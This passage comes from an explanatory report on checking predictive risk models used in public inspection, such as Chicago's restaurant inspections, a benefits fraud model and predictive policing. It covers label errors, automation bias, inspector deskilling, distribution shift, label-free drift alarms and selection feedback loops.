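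This test measured the model against citations, so faults in the citations affected its results. The model put all 99 restaurants last seen by purple inspectors among the first 234 visits, and 43 of them (43%) received a critical violation, compared with 16% of restaurants overall. The higher rate may be because those kitchens were worse, or because strict inspectors went back to them. The simulation also assumed that a violation found on one day would have been there on any other day of the two months. Kannan and colleagues doubted this, because violations of the temperature rules are more common in summer.

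The results after 2015 were harder to interpret. Kannan and colleagues compared 50,462 routine inspections with 17,088 inspections prompted by complaints, from January 2010 to June 2018. They reasoned that if the model helped inspectors catch hazards earlier, routine inspections should find at least as many violations as before, and complaint inspections should find the same number or fewer. Both rates rose, possibly because new restaurants were worse than the ones they replaced or because better training made inspectors stricter. City staff also suggested a third possible cause, that they had changed the inspection programme after feedback from the state health department. The city's records therefore can't confirm the 7.4-day gain, though it may be real.

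The city adopted a new food code in July 2018 and changed its violation categories, so the outcome the model had learned to predict no longer matched what inspectors recorded.

Chicago's experience weakens the argument for ending human checks. A model trained on inspectors' findings learns to predict those findings, including their errors. If the city had stopped inspections in 2015, the purple and brown inspectors' habits would have kept affecting the scores, and nobody would have had new records that could show this.

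### What label errors do to an estimate of recall

The example of the invented agency, whose true recall falls from 60% in year 1 to 30% in year 3, can show which errors matter most. Suppose the agency again estimates recall by inspecting a random sample of unflagged cases, this time one large enough that sampling error is negligible.

| How inspectors err | Estimated recall, year 1 | Estimated recall, year 3 |
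|---|---|---|
| They make no errors | 60% | 30% |
| They miss half of all problems, in flagged and unflagged cases alike | 60% | 30% |
| They find 90% of problems in flagged cases and 50% in unflagged ones | 73% | 44% |
| They find every problem but also report one in 2% of clean cases | 44% | 26% |
| They find every problem of the old kind and none of the new kind | 60% | 60% |

If inspectors miss half of all problems, flagged and unflagged alike, the estimate doesn't change, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same proportion. If they miss a larger share of the unflagged problems, the estimate is too high. In the third row, inspectors find 2,700 of the 3,000 flagged problems in year 1 but only 1,000 of the 2,000 unflagged ones, so the estimate is 73% (2,700 out of 3,700) when the true figure is 60%. This pattern is plausible, since the problems a model flags may also be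 the easiest to see. False findings lower the estimate, because there are so many clean cases that the model didn't flag. If inspectors wrongly report problems in 2% of those 93,000 cases, they record 1,860 false problems, almost as many as the 2,000 real ones the model missed.

In three of the four rows with errors, the estimate still falls sharply between year 1 and year 3, so imperfect inspectors would have alerted the agency. They fail only in the last row, where they don't recognise the new kind of problem at all. The agency therefore needs inspectors who can recognise the problem at least some of the time.

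Double inspection corrects for missed problems. Take the third row in year 1, and suppose the agency sends inspectors to a random 4% of the unflagged cases. Those 3,800 cases contain 80 problems. One inspector finds 40 of them, and the agency would scale that up to 1,000 missed problems when the true number is 2,000. A second inspector, working alone, also finds 40, of which 20 are the same as the first inspector's. The second inspector has therefore found half of the problems that the first is known to have found, which suggests that each of them finds about half of everything. The estimated total is

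first inspector's findings × second inspector's findings ÷ findings in common = 40 × 40 ÷ 20 = 80

Scaling this up gives the correct 2,000. The same procedure on a sample of flagged cases gives 3,000, and recall comes out at 60%. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals.

The method assumes that the two inspectors' misses are independent and that neither reports problems that don't exist. If 40 of the 80 problems are easy to see and the other 40 can't be found on an ordinary visit, both inspectors will find the same 40. The formula then gives a total of 40, and because the inspectors agree perfectly, nothing in their findings shows that they missed half the problems.

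A stricter reference check avoids this. The agency could choose a random tenth of the 3,760 cases that the first inspector called clean and examine them much more thoroughly, for example by taking equipment apart or testing samples in a laboratory. Those 376 checks should find about four problems, which scales up to about 40 in all 3,760 cases. Adding the original 40 gives 80. An estimate based on four findings is rough, and finding two or six instead would change the estimated recall to about 67% or 55%. But a stricter check can reveal problems that ordinary visits never find, and if the agency also applies it to a sample of reported problems, it exposes false ones.

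The reference has to be independent of the model as well as of the inspector. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis with and without help from a deliberately imperfect classifier. The classifier had learned from a public collection of labelled X-rays, which also supplied the labels for the 50 images. Measured against those labels, the classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Three radiology staff who hadn't seen the labels then graded the images and found 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

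Baltay and colleagues don't present their panel's judgments as the truth, since its members often disagreed before they conferred. The smaller set of images would also make any gain harder to detect. The risk they describe still applies to inspection, because if a model has learned to overlook what inspectors overlooked, its misses will match their findings and count as correct.

Label errors can also differ between groups. *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* describes speech-recognition software that appeared to perform differently for urban and rural populations in India until a careful and expensive cleaning of the labels removed the difference. An inspectorate with strict officers in one district and lenient ones in another could similarly mistake the difference in strictness for a difference in its model's performance.

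### Inspectors who see the model's answer

Labels can get worse once a model is in use. Inspectors who see its score may accept it without checking it properly (automation bias), and the model then looks more accurate than it is.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how large this effect can be. They recruited 410 online workers to label quotations from community conversations, many of them about health and vaccination, with a fixed list of themes. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw suggestions from the language model GPT-4, and others worked unaided. The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against those of each group using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of the unaided workers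 and 0.79 against the labels of those who had seen its suggestions.

Extra paperwork can also make people less likely to correct wrong suggestions. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect, while participants sceptical of AI caught more errors. Inspection systems that ask for a written reason only when the inspector overrules the model could create the same incentive to accept suggestions.

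Both experiments used online workers with little stake in the answer, and Schroeder and colleagues chose a task with no single right answer. Professionals seem to do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* found much weaker evidence for automation bias in studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a field trial with 4,681 cases in which child protection workers saw an algorithm's risk assessment while deciding what to investigate. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the algorithm, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%.

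These results make it reasonable to show inspectors a score to improve their decisions, but the resulting labels may still be unsafe for testing the model, because a modest bias can be enough to spoil the test. Suppose inspectors who see a low score look less carefully and find 25% of the problems in unflagged cases instead of 50%. The agency would then estimate recall in year 3 at 61%, twice the true figure. Hiding the score has few drawbacks but may not be enough. Chicago's inspectors didn't see the scores, yet Kannan and colleagues warn that an inspector who notices a restaurant near the top of the schedule may guess why and judge it more strictly.

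### Inspectors who lose practice

An agency might plan to keep a few skilled inspectors in reserve to test its model when doubts arise. This works only if the inspectors keep their skill, and the best-known evidence that they might not comes from medicine.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting bowel growths. Afterwards, doctors examined some patients with the software and some without. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without the software in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000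 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

Other explanations are possible because the study wasn't a randomised comparison of the two periods, and the patients differed somewhat between them. Zhou also notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software, and the adjusted analysis showed no significant gain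 or loss after it was removed. The two studies used different measures, and several of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial doesn't rule out a small loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the wider medical literature and concluded that the evidence doesn't establish the size or duration of any harm from relying on AI.

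Skill loss among public inspectors is therefore a plausible risk of unknown size. The doctors in both studies kept examining patients throughout. An agency that ends routine visits takes away its inspectors' practice, which is a bigger change than either study measured.

### What imperfect findings can still measure

Inspectors' findings are weakest as a count of problems, because the count changes whenever inspectors change their habits. In King County, the health department began displaying restaurant ratings publicly and hired independent contractors to observe kitchens without reporting to the owners. The department's inspectors then cited fewer critical violations, but according to Ho and Elias, the evaluation found no appreciable effect of the ratings on risky practices. Without the contractors' observations, the county could have concluded that restaurants had become cleaner when inspectors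 had become more lenient.

Comparisons are more reliable if the same inspectors judge both sides in the same period without knowing the scores. If the invented agency retrains its staff and they find 59% of problems instead of 50%, its estimate of all problems in year 1 rises from 2,500 to 2,950, even though the cases are the same. Its estimate of recall stays at 60%, provided the training helps equally with flagged and unflagged cases.

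Chicago could have tested its 7.4-day gain by letting the model order the visits for a random half of its restaurants and keeping the usual order for the rest, with the same inspectors covering both. Stricter training would have raised violation rates in both halves, so any difference in how soon inspectors found violations would have come from the model's schedule.

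## How models go out of date, and what can be seen without labels

When Chicago changed its food code, city staff knew that what the model was meant to predict had changed. Most changes that put a model out of date are not announced. A model reflects the cases it learned from, but the cases, their problems and the relationship between the two all keep changing after training. These changes are called distribution shifts, and whether an agency can notice one without inspections depends on what has changed.

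### Three kinds of distribution shift

In the notation used earlier, the probability of meeting a case with features X and outcome Y (problem or no problem) splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

In a covariate shift, the mix of cases, P(X), changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. This happens, for example, when a city licenses hundreds of new food trucks and food trucks remain as risky as before.

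In label shift, the share of cases with a problem, P(Y), changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. A hard winter cracks more rails, but a cracked rail produces the same sensor reading as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. The model is trained when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and in January it suddenly reports pneumonia in 5%. The paper connects label shift with outcomes that cause the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift with features that cause the outcome. By that reasoning, label shift suits a track sensor, and covariate shift is the better guess for a restaurant's licence records.

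In a concept shift, the relationship between features and outcomes changes, so cases with the same features have a different chance of a problem. If advice on hiding a partner's income spreads among benefit claimants, the forms look the same as last year's, but more of them are false. Label shift also changes P(Y | X), since a cough is more likely to indicate pneumonia during an epidemic, but unlike concept shift, it does so in a regular way that an analyst can correct for.

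A covariate shift leaves a trace in the inputs by definition, provided the agency records the features that changed. A label shift leaves one if problem cases look different from clean cases, because their features then become more common. A concept shift need not leave any trace. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, and its model flags the 1,000 that list a second address:

| | Problems in 1,000 flagged claims | Problems in 9,000 unflagged claims | Recall |
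|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 400 | 100 | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% |
| After the shift | 400 | 600 | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% |

Recall, the share of problem claims that the model flags, has halved even though the office receives the same forms in the same proportions, the model gives them the same scores, and inspectors still find problems in 40% of flagged claims.

### People who learn what gets flagged

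Some shifts are deliberate. Claimants, taxpayers and restaurant owners have good reason to find out what triggers an inspection. The 500 extra problems in the benefits office could come from people who had heard that second addresses attract checks and so listed only one. If their forms match those of the honest claimants they replace, the office's data don't change.

Adaptation is easier to notice when existing offenders change their answers. If 300 of the 400 offenders in the flagged group drop their second address, the number of flagged claims falls from 1,000 to 700, the hit rate from 40% to 14%, and recall from 80% to 20%. The office would see the first two changes but not the fall in recall, and a manager could easily mistake the drop in flags for better compliance.

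Statistical tests are weakest against people who adapt. Most tests on complex data first compress many features into a few numbers, and Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that it is trivial to construct a shift that leaves those numbers unchanged. They think such shifts are very unlikely unless somebody causes them deliberately, and they don't offer their tests as a defence against worst-case attacks. An ordinary taxpayer probably couldn't construct one, but a preparer who files hundreds of returns a year and sees which ones the agency audits could learn much more.

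An agency's own choice of cases can also shift its later data, even if nobody outside the agency adapts.

### How often models decline with age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how models age on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They paired each dataset with four standard types of model, giving 128 pairs, and ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each, they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date, then measured its error on data from a random later date. Models got worse with age in 91% of the pairs.

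Vela and colleagues picked datasets without abrupt changes and models that started out accurate. Some models still declined slowly, and others failed suddenly after staying accurate for a long time. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate. They conclude that changes in the data alone can't explain when models fail.

The 91% figure is a good reason to expect ageing, but a poor guide to how severe it will be in public inspection. It includes both mild and severe declines. The models also predicted quantities such as tomorrow's temperature, and none of them made decisions in a live public service.

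Medical models vary in how much they degrade over time. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports that a clinical model trained on a single year of records lost 11.5% of its performance within two years at Duke, a US health system. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days and found little or no decline in the half-year periods that followed.

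The closest case to public inspection comes from Burkina Faso. Aid programmes often pick poor households with a formula that estimates poverty from recorded household characteristics, or they ask the community to rank its members. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes a study by Hillebrecht and colleagues that compared the two. The formula was better at the start. Both methods got noticeably worse over time, but the formula did so faster, and the community rankings were better after one year. The rankings lasted longer partly because people implicitly gave weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty.

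The comparison in Burkina Faso reversed within a year, which is short compared with the age of some IRS risk scores. That doesn't prove the old scores were wrong, because some models do last, but an agency can't tell from a model's age alone whether it is still accurate.

All of these studies had recorded outcomes to check the models against. An agency that has stopped collecting outcomes has only the inputs and the model's output, and researchers have developed four main ways to use them.

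### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The simplest check compares recent inputs with those from the training period. In a two-sample test, an analyst takes a sample from each period, measures the difference between them, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, for instance, measures the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distribution curves in the two samples. The result is informative about accuracy only if accuracy tends to change when the inputs do.

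Rabanser and colleagues compared tests for detecting data shifts without labels on two collections of small images, which they altered by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing part of one category. The best approach tested a model's output scores for the images instead of the raw images. It detected 47% of the shifts from 50 new images and 79% from 10,000. It caught 78% of large shifts from 50 images, but only 54% of small shifts from 10,000. When only a tenth of the images had changed, it caught 66% from 10,000. A new kind of fraud usually affects a small share of cases, so it would be among the harder shifts to detect.

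Banks have long used a similar check on credit scorecards, because a year can pass before they know which customers default. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the population stability index (PSI) as something of an industry standard. An analyst divides a feature into groups and compares each group's share in the training data, q, with its share now, p:

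PSI = sum over all groups of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. If second-address claims at the benefits office doubled from 10% to 20% of all claims, the PSI would be only 0.08, and if they tripled, it would be 0.27. The classification is also unreliable near the cut-offs. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) describes a simulated change designed to have a PSI of about 0.25, and 27.5% of the simulated datasets fell below 0.25.

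Small samples cause the opposite error, false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing changed. With a cut-off of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on about 12 days at 150 records, and on almost none at 250 or more. The KS test gave a false alarm on less than one day in 30 at every sample size, and it detected up to 90% of the days with a real change. Maximum mean discrepancy, another popular method, gave equally few false alarms but also missed the real changes.

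Even a reliable alarm shows only that the inputs have changed. If second-address claims at the benefits office doubled and the link stayed the same, recall would rise from 80% to 90%. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender checks everybody's credit record. Each customer then has one more enquiry on file and gets a riskier score on a scorecard, although nobody's risk has changed.

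*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) shows how weakly changes in a model's inputs can be related to its performance. In experiments with a model for radio signals, an alarm based on the inputs went off in 43% of time windows in one harmless condition, but in only 13% of windows in another condition where the model had become much worse. Over all conditions, it went off in 38% of harmful windows and 31% of harmless ones. A monitor that tracked the model's estimation error went off in 82% of harmful windows and 9% of harmless ones.

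Concept shift can occur without any change in a model's inputs, as in the benefits office example, where the PSI is exactly zero and no two-sample test can detect the shift. du Pisanie and colleagues warn of a realistic case in which inflation or higher interest rates make borrowers less able to repay while a scorecard's inputs stay stable. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) suggests testing for this weakness in advance. The paper simulates a survey on mental health among technology workers, then strengthens or weakens the relationships between its variables step by step to find the point at which a model fails. This exposed weaknesses that standard statistical monitors miss. An agency could use such a simulation to learn which changes would hurt its model most, but not whether they have happened.

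### Estimating the problem rate from the flags

An analyst who is willing to assume a label shift can do more than raise an alarm. Lipton and colleagues' method, black box shift estimation, has three steps:

1. On old labelled cases, measure how often the model flags problem cases and how often it flags clean ones.
2. Count the share of new cases that the model flags.
3. Work out which problem rate would produce that share.

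The benefits office's model originally flagged 400 of 500 problem claims (80%) and 600 of 9,500 clean ones (6.3%). Suppose it flags 1,368 of the next 10,000 claims, or 13.7%. Then

problem rate = (13.7% − 6.3%) ÷ (80% − 6.3%) = 10%

so the office would estimate that problems had doubled from 500 to 1,000. The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. It only has to flag problem cases and clean cases at different rates, and the training data must include both. Lipton and colleagues found that their test detected label shifts in images of handwritten digits nearly as well as one that used the true labels. They also traced earlier versions of the idea back to an epidemiology paper from 1966.

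*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) sorts the available methods into two families. One, which includes black box shift estimation, relies on counts of right and wrong verdicts. The other looks for the problem rate that best explains the model's probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds a more recent method, which estimates the new rate from a classifier's scores.

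Label-shift estimation can't tell an agency worried about recall whether its model has started to miss a larger share of problem cases. The method assumes that problem cases look the same as before, which means the model flags the same share of them and recall can't change. An agency can still use it to learn that problems have become more common, and that its hit rate should have gone up.

The method gives the wrong answer for the concept shift in the benefits office. The model still flags 1,000 claims, so the estimated problem rate is (10% − 6.3%) ÷ (80% − 6.3%) = 5%, the same as before the shift, although the true rate is now 10%.

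### Predicting accuracy from the model's confidence

Many models attach a probability to each verdict, and verdicts with a higher probability are usually right more often. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use this to predict a model's error rate on unlabelled cases, with a method called average thresholded confidence. The analyst first measures the model's error rate on labelled cases that it did not train on, say 7%, and then sets a probability cut-off so that 7% of those cases fall below it. If 12% of new, unlabelled cases fall below the same cut-off, the predicted error rate is 12%.

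The method works if the relationship between confidence and correctness stays the same. Garg and colleagues tested it on image and text collections in which the new data differed from the old through image distortions, different sources or unfamiliar subgroups. It was usually two to four times more accurate than earlier methods, and its average error on most collections was between 0.4 and 5.8 percentage points. With subgroups that were absent from training, such as new breeds of animal, the best version's average error ranged from about 7 to 18 points, though this was still lower than its competitors' error. That range matters most to an inspectorate because a new kind of violation is an unfamiliar subgroup.

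*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares two ways to estimate a radar model's performance without labels. One averages the model's confidence, and the other, a newer method, uses the mix of outcomes in the training data as its reference. Most of the newer method's estimates of the error rate were within 0.1 of the truth, and it was less sensitive than averaging to changes in what the detector reported.

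An error of that size would be too large for most inspection models, because problems are so rare that missing many of them barely lowers accuracy. Before the concept shift, the benefits office's model made 600 false flags and missed 100 problems, so it was right on 93% of claims. Afterwards it made 600 false flags and missed 600 problems, so it was right on 88%. Accuracy fell by five points while recall halved. A method that is typically off by several points could easily fail to detect that drop. Here it certainly would, because the forms and the model's confidence scores are unchanged, so the method would again predict 93%.

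### Predicting accuracy from disagreement between models

Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points tend to agree on familiar cases and differ on unfamiliar ones. The simplest method based on this, generalized disagreement equality, uses the share of new cases on which they differ as the estimated error rate. In tests by Garg and colleagues, its estimates were about five or six percentage points off on average for several image collections, but 18 points off for Amazon product reviews and 24 for handwritten digits from other sources.

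A more sensitive version, Detectron, trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. If the critic disagrees much more on the new data than it could on familiar cases, the old data doesn't determine how to judge the new cases, and the deployed model's verdicts there are doubtful. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) identifies a mathematical flaw in the objectives for training such critics and proposes a replacement. For two-outcome verdicts, such as problem or no problem, the replacement is equivalent to Detectron's original objective, so most inspectorates would gain nothing from the change.

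Nguyen and colleagues designed a variant, D3M, that needs less computation and doesn't need the training data after launch. They train the model so that its last layer can produce many plausible versions of the model. On familiar data, they repeatedly draw a set of versions, find the one that disagrees most with the main model, and record how often it disagrees. Once the model is in use, they repeat the calculation on new cases and raise an alarm if the disagreement rate is higher than nearly all the recorded rates.

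D3M detected the model's decline on heart patients from other hospitals 69% of the time from samples of 50 patients, compared with 82% for Detectron and 98% for a simple two-sample test that trains a classifier to tell old patients from new ones. On images of tissue from other hospitals, D3M detected the decline 99% of the time. Its main advantage was in the hospital records after 2018, where it raised few false alarms while other methods flagged harmless changes. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell and D3M raised an alarm.

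The guarantee that D3M detects real decline depends on the stated assumption that the rule linking cases to the truth is the same in training and in use, which excludes concept shift. Two models trained on the benefits office's old records would both have learned that claims with one address are nearly always honest, and they would keep agreeing even if that stopped being true.

### Why unlabelled data can't settle the question

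All four methods fail on the same example, and better engineering can't fix this. Garg and colleagues proved that complete knowledge of the old cases, their outcomes and the new cases' inputs isn't enough, in general, to work out a model's accuracy on the new cases. That also requires an assumption about the shift that leaves only one possible P(Y | X) for the new cases, so no method works for every kind of shift.

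The number of problems the benefits office should infer from its 1,368 flags depends on what has changed. If the mix of claims has changed, the office should apply the old problem rates of 40% and 1.1% to the new numbers of claims with and without a second address. If the share of problems has changed, it should use the old recall. If the link between claim features and problems has changed among unflagged claims, the number of problems among those claims could be almost anything.

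| Assumed kind of shift | Problems in 1,368 flagged claims | Problems in 8,632 unflagged claims | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 547 | 96 | 85% |
| Label shift | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Concept shift, in unflagged claims only | 547 | 0 to 8,632 | 6% to 100% |

Inspecting the flagged claims would help to rule out label shift, which implies a hit rate of 58% instead of 40%. It couldn't distinguish covariate shift from concept shift, because they differ only in claims that nobody inspects. The office also can't diagnose the kind of shift first and then pick a method. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that kinds of shift are generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

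Collecting more unlabeled inputs doesn't help either. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for models that return a set of possible answers rather than one. They constructed two versions of the truth that fit the same old labels and the same new inputs but require different sets of answers. Even an unlimited supply of new inputs could not show which version is correct. They stress that label-free methods are still useful, since these can give sound guarantees under a justified assumption, such as covariate shift.

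The assumption that P(Y | X) stays the same is most plausible when the link between X and Y is physical and nobody gains by changing it, as with a crack and its sensor reading. It is least plausible when the person being inspected fills in the form. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on estimating performance without labels starts from strong assumptions about the source of the change, commonly this one, and examines cases where the population changes and the data become faulty at the same time.

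### What an alarm is good for

Label-free alarms work best when a data feed breaks. Suppose a software update empties the second-address field on every form, and the benefits office's model stops flagging anything. Comparing the new inputs with earlier ones reveals the empty field the same day. Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that a few dozen cases are enough to detect a large fault like this. A subtler fault, such as a field missing from a tenth of claims, might take months to show up in inspection results alone. Comparing inputs takes no inspector time and covers every claim, including those the model passes.

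These are good reasons to run such alarms everywhere, especially since the alarms are inexpensive. A quiet alarm means only that the recorded inputs or scores haven't changed by more than the test can detect at that sample size. It may rule out a broken feed or a large change in the mix of cases. But the alarm can't detect a concept shift that doesn't change the inputs, so its silence isn't evidence that the model is accurate.

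The radio experiments allow a rough calculation of how little a manager can learn from a quiet alarm. Suppose a manager thinks there is an even chance that the model has become harmful. The input alarm stays quiet in 62% of harmful windows and 69% of harmless ones, so after a quiet reading the chance that the model is harmful is 62 ÷ (62 + 69), or 47%, barely below the 50% the manager started with. The monitor that tracked the error stayed quiet in 18% of harmful windows and 91% of harmless ones, so after a quiet reading from it the chance would be 18 ÷ (18 + 91), or about 17%. Alarms in public inspection may perform better or worse than this input alarm, but few agencies could tell which, because measuring an alarm's performance takes labels.

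After an alarm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the model's verdicts on the new cases that differ most from the old ones. In their experiments this took a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as there were new cases. It works well for food trucks and broken feeds. In the benefits office, the 500 new problem claims look like ordinary ones, so picking out unusual cases wouldn't find them. Only checks that don't depend on how a claim looks, such as random ones, could do that. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) recovered a model's true performance in a simulated hospital by withholding its alerts at random.

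## How a model's own selections distort its later data

A feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs shape the data later used to train or judge it. Public inspection has two main kinds. In a selection loop, the model chooses which cases inspectors check, and the agency then retrains or judges the model on what they find. In a response loop, people change their behaviour because of the model's decisions, so the cases themselves change.

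Selection loops are easy to build by accident. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows that the UK's benefits department feeds the outcomes of its reviews back into the model that picked the claims. An article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website reports that Rotterdam trained its welfare fraud model on people the city had already investigated. Neither source measures how much the records were distorted, so the best evidence on how these loops behave comes from mathematics and simulation.

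### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. They represented it as an urn of coloured balls. The same model works for a health department with one inspector and two districts, North and South:

1. Put one red ball in the urn for each violation on record in North, and one black ball for each in South.
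2. Draw a ball at random, send the inspector to that district, and put the ball back.
3. If the inspector finds a violation, add another ball of the same colour.
4. Repeat.

Suppose 20% of kitchens are dirty in both districts, but the department starts with 30 violations on record in North and 10 in South, perhaps because an earlier inspector lived in North. If the next 1,000 visits follow the averages, they go like this:

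| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Violations on record at the start | 30 | 10 |
| Visits | 750 | 250 |
| New violations found | 150 | 50 |
| Violations on record at the end | 180 | 60 |
| Share of the record | 75% | 25% |

The record is six times longer but just as inaccurate. Ensign and colleagues show that North's long-run share of visits is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting counts of 30 and 10 violations. South ends up with at least half of the visits in fewer than one run in a thousand. With starting counts of three and one, it would do so in one run in eight, because early luck matters more when the record is short. The true rate of dirty kitchens has no effect on the final shares.

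The department could spot the error by dividing violations by visits, which gives 20% in both districts. Ensign and colleagues build this correction into the feedback loop by keeping each new finding with a probability equal to the other district's share of visits. The department therefore keeps a quarter of North's 150 new findings and three quarters of South's 50, or about 38 from each. North's share of the record falls from 75% to 59%, and moves closer to 50% each time the department repeats the procedure. This is a random version of inverse probability weighting, and the department can apply it to the inputs without altering the software.

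Like other weighting methods, the correction needs some visits to every district. Ensign and colleagues also assume that officers find problems at the true rate wherever they go, and warn that the correction may fail otherwise.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the loop on drug crime in Oakland, California. For a benchmark independent of police data, they combined a synthetic population matching the city's demographics with a national survey of drug use. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in places outside them.

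Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of policing software, on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent targeted patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same. The simulation did not yet include a feedback loop, and the algorithm was only reproducing a bias already in the records.

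To simulate a feedback loop, they assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to the next day's data. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted places and elsewhere then grew wider and wider, compared with a run without the extra crimes.

Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor benchmark. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked, answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. It also correctly notes that the feedback result doesn't depend on the benchmark. But the result does depend on the 20%, which *To predict and serve?* assumes rather than measures, so the simulation doesn't show how much extra crime real patrols find.

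### Judging a model by the cases it chose

An agency can be caught in a selection loop without retraining its model. In the two districts, a manager might check the forecast that three quarters of violations would be in North. Of the 200 violations inspectors found, 150 were there, so the forecast looks perfect. A forecast that matched any other split of the visits would have looked just as good, because the department found violations wherever it inspected.

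Hit rates can mislead in the same way. *ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2016) simulates a population in which half of all cases are positive (problem cases, in inspection terms) and a classifier chooses the top-scoring half for checking. Cook measured the classifier's quality by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen problem case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. A weak classifier with an AUC of 0.59 had a hit rate of 56%. An agency might be pleased with that rate if it didn't know that random visits would find problems 50% of the time.

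The distortion is worse when an agency compares two models. Cook tested a classifier with a true AUC of 0.83 on only the cases it had chosen, and it scored 0.72. A different classifier with the same true AUC, whose scores were unrelated to the ones used to choose the cases, scored 0.94. An agency that tested both on its inspection files would replace its model with one that was no better. Cook's correction recovers the true AUC of the model that chose the cases, but it assumes that scores and underlying risk follow a bell curve.

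This can push an automatically updated model in the wrong direction. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit-checking system that adjusts its own rules every 500 cases. Analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones. With the invented agency's year 1 figures, each batch would contain 10 false alarms and 10 missed problems. Analysts would see all the false alarms but, on average, only one missed problem every two batches. A system that corrects the errors found in review would therefore learn to flag fewer cases. To prevent this, the system in the paper adopts a change only if it passes a test on a separate set of cases.

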